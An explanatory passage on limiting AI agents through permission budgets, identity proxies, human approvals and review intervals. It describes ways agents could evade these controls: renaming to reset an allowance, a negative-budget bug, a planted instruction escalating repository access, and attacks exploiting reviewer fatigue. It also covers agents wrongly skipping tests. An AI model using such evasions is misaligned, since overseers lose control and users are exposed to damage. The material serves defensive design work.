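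Malhotra also considers whether anyone would notice a mistake. If an agent wrongly turns a skipped software test back on, the test fails and someone can skip it again. But when an agent skips a test it should have left on, every check could pass while a bug reaches customers. Agents may therefore restore tests, but only people may skip them.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, would apply a refilling budget to the permissions an agent holds, whether or not it uses them. The agent starts with a small baseline and borrows extra permissions for a limited time. Each one draws on the budget for every minute the agent keeps it. Permission to write costs more than permission to read, and prices rise with repeated requests and as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Over any period, they prove that

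extra authority held × time ≤ starting balance + refill + approved top-ups

where the left-hand side adds up the weight of every extra permission over the minutes the agent held it. The result assumes that the agent has no other source of authority and that the system can withdraw permissions immediately.

The paper's simulated example has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute. A planted instruction makes an agent ask for one private code repository after another. The agent gets access to eight but doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. A separate ban, which no amount of budget can override, stops it from publishing the code.

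The budget did less than this might suggest, because an agent can copy a file in seconds and could have read much of the code before losing access. An empty budget would also be full again after two hours. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit restricts exposure, not harm. They advise companies to forbid actions whose misuse nobody can undo, or to require approval each time. This resembles Malhotra's undo test and leaves the refilling budget for actions whose mistakes people can repair.

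### A new name must not bring a new budget

An agent that chooses its own identity can escape any limit attached to that identity. In Malhotra's example, an agent that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" calls itself "Sachin two" and gets a new allowance. Anthropic's team prevents this with a proxy, a program that every outgoing request must pass through. The proxy holds the real credentials and adds an identity that the agent can't edit. The cluster copies that identity to any jobs the agent starts there, and their child jobs inherit it.

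This inheritance is essential when agents delegate. Twenty sub-agents with the same identity can share one allowance of 20 deletions an hour. If each had its own identity and allowance, together they could make 400 deletions an hour. The identity must also outlast a session, or the agent could get a new allowance by restarting. Parkinson and colleagues attach the budget to the owner's credentials, so all the agents working under those credentials draw on the same balance.

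*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources. The defence permanently records each grant against a particular part of the task, so retrying the work, restarting the program or renaming the agent doesn't create another grant. Faulty arithmetic can also renew a budget by accident. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, accepted negative amounts when an agent divided its budget, so a parent agent could increase its own allowance by giving a child a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version.

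### What happens at zero

If the agent stops when its budget runs out, a budget that refills may only make it wait until the next hour, but a fixed total leaves the work unfinished until someone renews the budget.

Another response is to let the agent continue with fewer powers. Parkinson and colleagues propose returning it to its baseline permissions. Teams that run online services already follow a similar rule. They set a reliability target and treat the failures it permits as an error budget. In an example from Real Python's *error budget*, a 99.9 per cent target allows 1,000 failures in a million requests. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* requires a team that has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks to halt most changes and releases. According to Real Python, the most urgent repairs and security fixes can continue, and the freeze ends when the balance is positive again.

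This seems the best default for most agents. A purchasing agent that has used up its allowance of orders could still compare quotes and prepare drafts for a manager. If it could also finish any steps already under way, the company would lose little work.

The third response is to ask a person. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, limits how many changes an agent can make in each period. Problems go to a person if the agent's repairs keep failing or a change doesn't help. An approval covers one exact command and then expires.

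Parkinson and colleagues propose combining pending requests into one. In their example, the owner sees a single request for access to 22 private repositories from an agent that was supposed to summarise a list of issues. This is easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate requests for one repository each. If the owner approves, the agent can use the extra budget only for the approved permissions and only during that task.

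Any kind of approval adds authority. A budget of 20 deletions that a manager renews four times allows 100 deletions in total. The total stays finite only if the company also limits the number and size of renewals, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did when they capped the extra orders that people could approve. Automatic renewal needs a limit for the same reason. In their simulation, budgets that reset in each of three periods let through 72 per cent of a campaign paced across those periods.

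### Human attention runs out too

A limit on renewals matters more because people often don't examine each request carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. If a manager approved renewals at that rate regardless of what the agent was doing, there would be about 32 renewals on average before the first refusal, and a budget of 20 deletions would grow to about 670. Most of the requests in Anthropic's data are probably harmless, so a careful manager should refuse renewals more often than this, but approving requests can become a habit.

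Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to justify making that check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so developers may be more careful in practice. The decline over a session is still a good reason to treat attention as limited.

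Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, which gives some support for asking people fewer, larger questions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval if the agent can't make progress. This gives the decision to the human reviewers, who did worse in the test, although a series of blocked actions should at least make them suspicious.

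*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskier 64 per cent, the figure fell to 42 per cent. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it doesn't establish the right number of requests for real people. Another simulation showed how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time against a system that sent most routine actions for review, but failed against one that sent only a quarter of them.

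People may also approve requests that their own rules were meant to catch. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of participants decided in advance whether an agent could take certain kinds of action, had to ask first, or was forbidden to take them. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, 133 of which the participants had approved when asked.

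In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent approved them by default, and 34 per cent had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported and may overstate how careful people are.

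The survey also suggests that limits make people more willing to delegate. About 81 per cent of respondents were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded, and 69 per cent were less likely to let an agent delete files. Some interviewees cared whether they could recover the files. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request state whether the action can be undone and how.

*Beyond Code Generation* requires a plan to fit a budget for human attention as well as budgets for money and risk. Suppose each deletion needs a manager's approval, each approval takes three minutes, and the manager can spend 30 minutes a day on them. The agent can then make ten deletions a day, even if its other budgets allow 480. The paper also proposes stopping an agent or calling in a person before any budget runs out if the agent keeps repeating itself or its progress no longer justifies the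 resources it uses.

### How long agents can run between reviews

If people can't examine every action, they have to decide how often to check the work as a whole. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, estimates how long a chain of agents can run before its quality falls below an acceptable level:

T = (C − p − λH) / μ

C is the best quality the chain can achieve, and p is the lowest quality the company will accept. H measures the complexity of the workflow in bits, λ is the quality lost per bit, and μ is the rate at which quality declines. The numerator is how far quality can fall before it reaches p, and dividing it by μ gives the time that takes.

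In Azevedo's reconstruction of a software team's workflow, C is 0.86, p is 0.75 and λH is about 0.046, which leaves a margin of 0.064. Quality falls by 0.012 per unit of time, so the chain can run for about 5.3 units. If the unit is a week, the company would need to review the work about every five weeks.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in C because the margin is small. If C were 0.83 instead of 0.86, the time would fall to 2.8 units. The formula also gives an average, so quality will sometimes fall below the limit sooner. Azevedo tested it only in simulations based on the same assumptions, and it still overestimated the times by about 20 per cent. A company could use it to choose a first review date, but should then measure how fast quality declines.

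Azevedo's warning about what to measure is more widely useful. At the review stage of the same workflow, 62 per cent of results were right before correction and 90 per cent afterwards. A company that looked only at the corrected work might reduce the checking that made the results look good. It should therefore judge an agent by its work before anyone corrects it.

These estimates suggest a way to combine refilling with a finite total. The allowance could refill every hour but expire on the review date unless someone had examined a sample of the agent's uncorrected work. The agent could then do routine work without asking, but the company wouldn't have authorised it to continue indefinitely.

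### Who should set the size

The principal, or someone it appoints, has to set the size of the budget, because a limit that the agent could raise itself would not constrain it. Parkinson and colleagues divide this job between the agent's owner, who decides which extra permissions the agent may borrow, and the organisation's security staff, who decide which combinations it may never hold. Malhotra would give an agent a larger allowance for deletions in its own namespace than in a shared one, where a mistake would affect more people.

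An error budget follows from a reliability target, but few companies have a target for mistaken deletions. They could instead base a cap on how much damage they can repair and how long they take to notice it. If engineers can restore 60 workloads and would notice a fault within three hours, they could let the agent delete up to 20 workloads an hour. Faster detection would justify a higher cap even if the agent hadn't improved.

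Demand for more authority is weak evidence for increasing a budget. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that if an agent repeatedly borrows the same permission, the agent's owner should consider adding it to the baseline, but they point out that frequent use shows only that the permission is needed, not that it is safe to hold permanently. Past approvals are also weak evidence, since Salerno and colleagues found that people may approve requests out of habit, tiredness or haste.

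Records of mistakes are more useful. *Beyond Code Generation* recommends adjusting an agent's autonomy according to reversed changes, defects found after release, reviewers' corrections and requests for help. But a short record without mistakes is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Even if 100 deletions were independent and all correct, the true error rate could plausibly be almost 3 per cent, which would mean about 14 mistakes in a day of 480 deletions.

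Deletions are also rarely independent. A single faulty filter led the cleanup agent to make about 200 at once. Similarly, a hundred correct deletions from one working filter are closer to one successful trial than to a hundred. Before raising the cap, a company should count separate cleanup jobs rather than individual deletions, and test what the agent does when its filter returns nothing.
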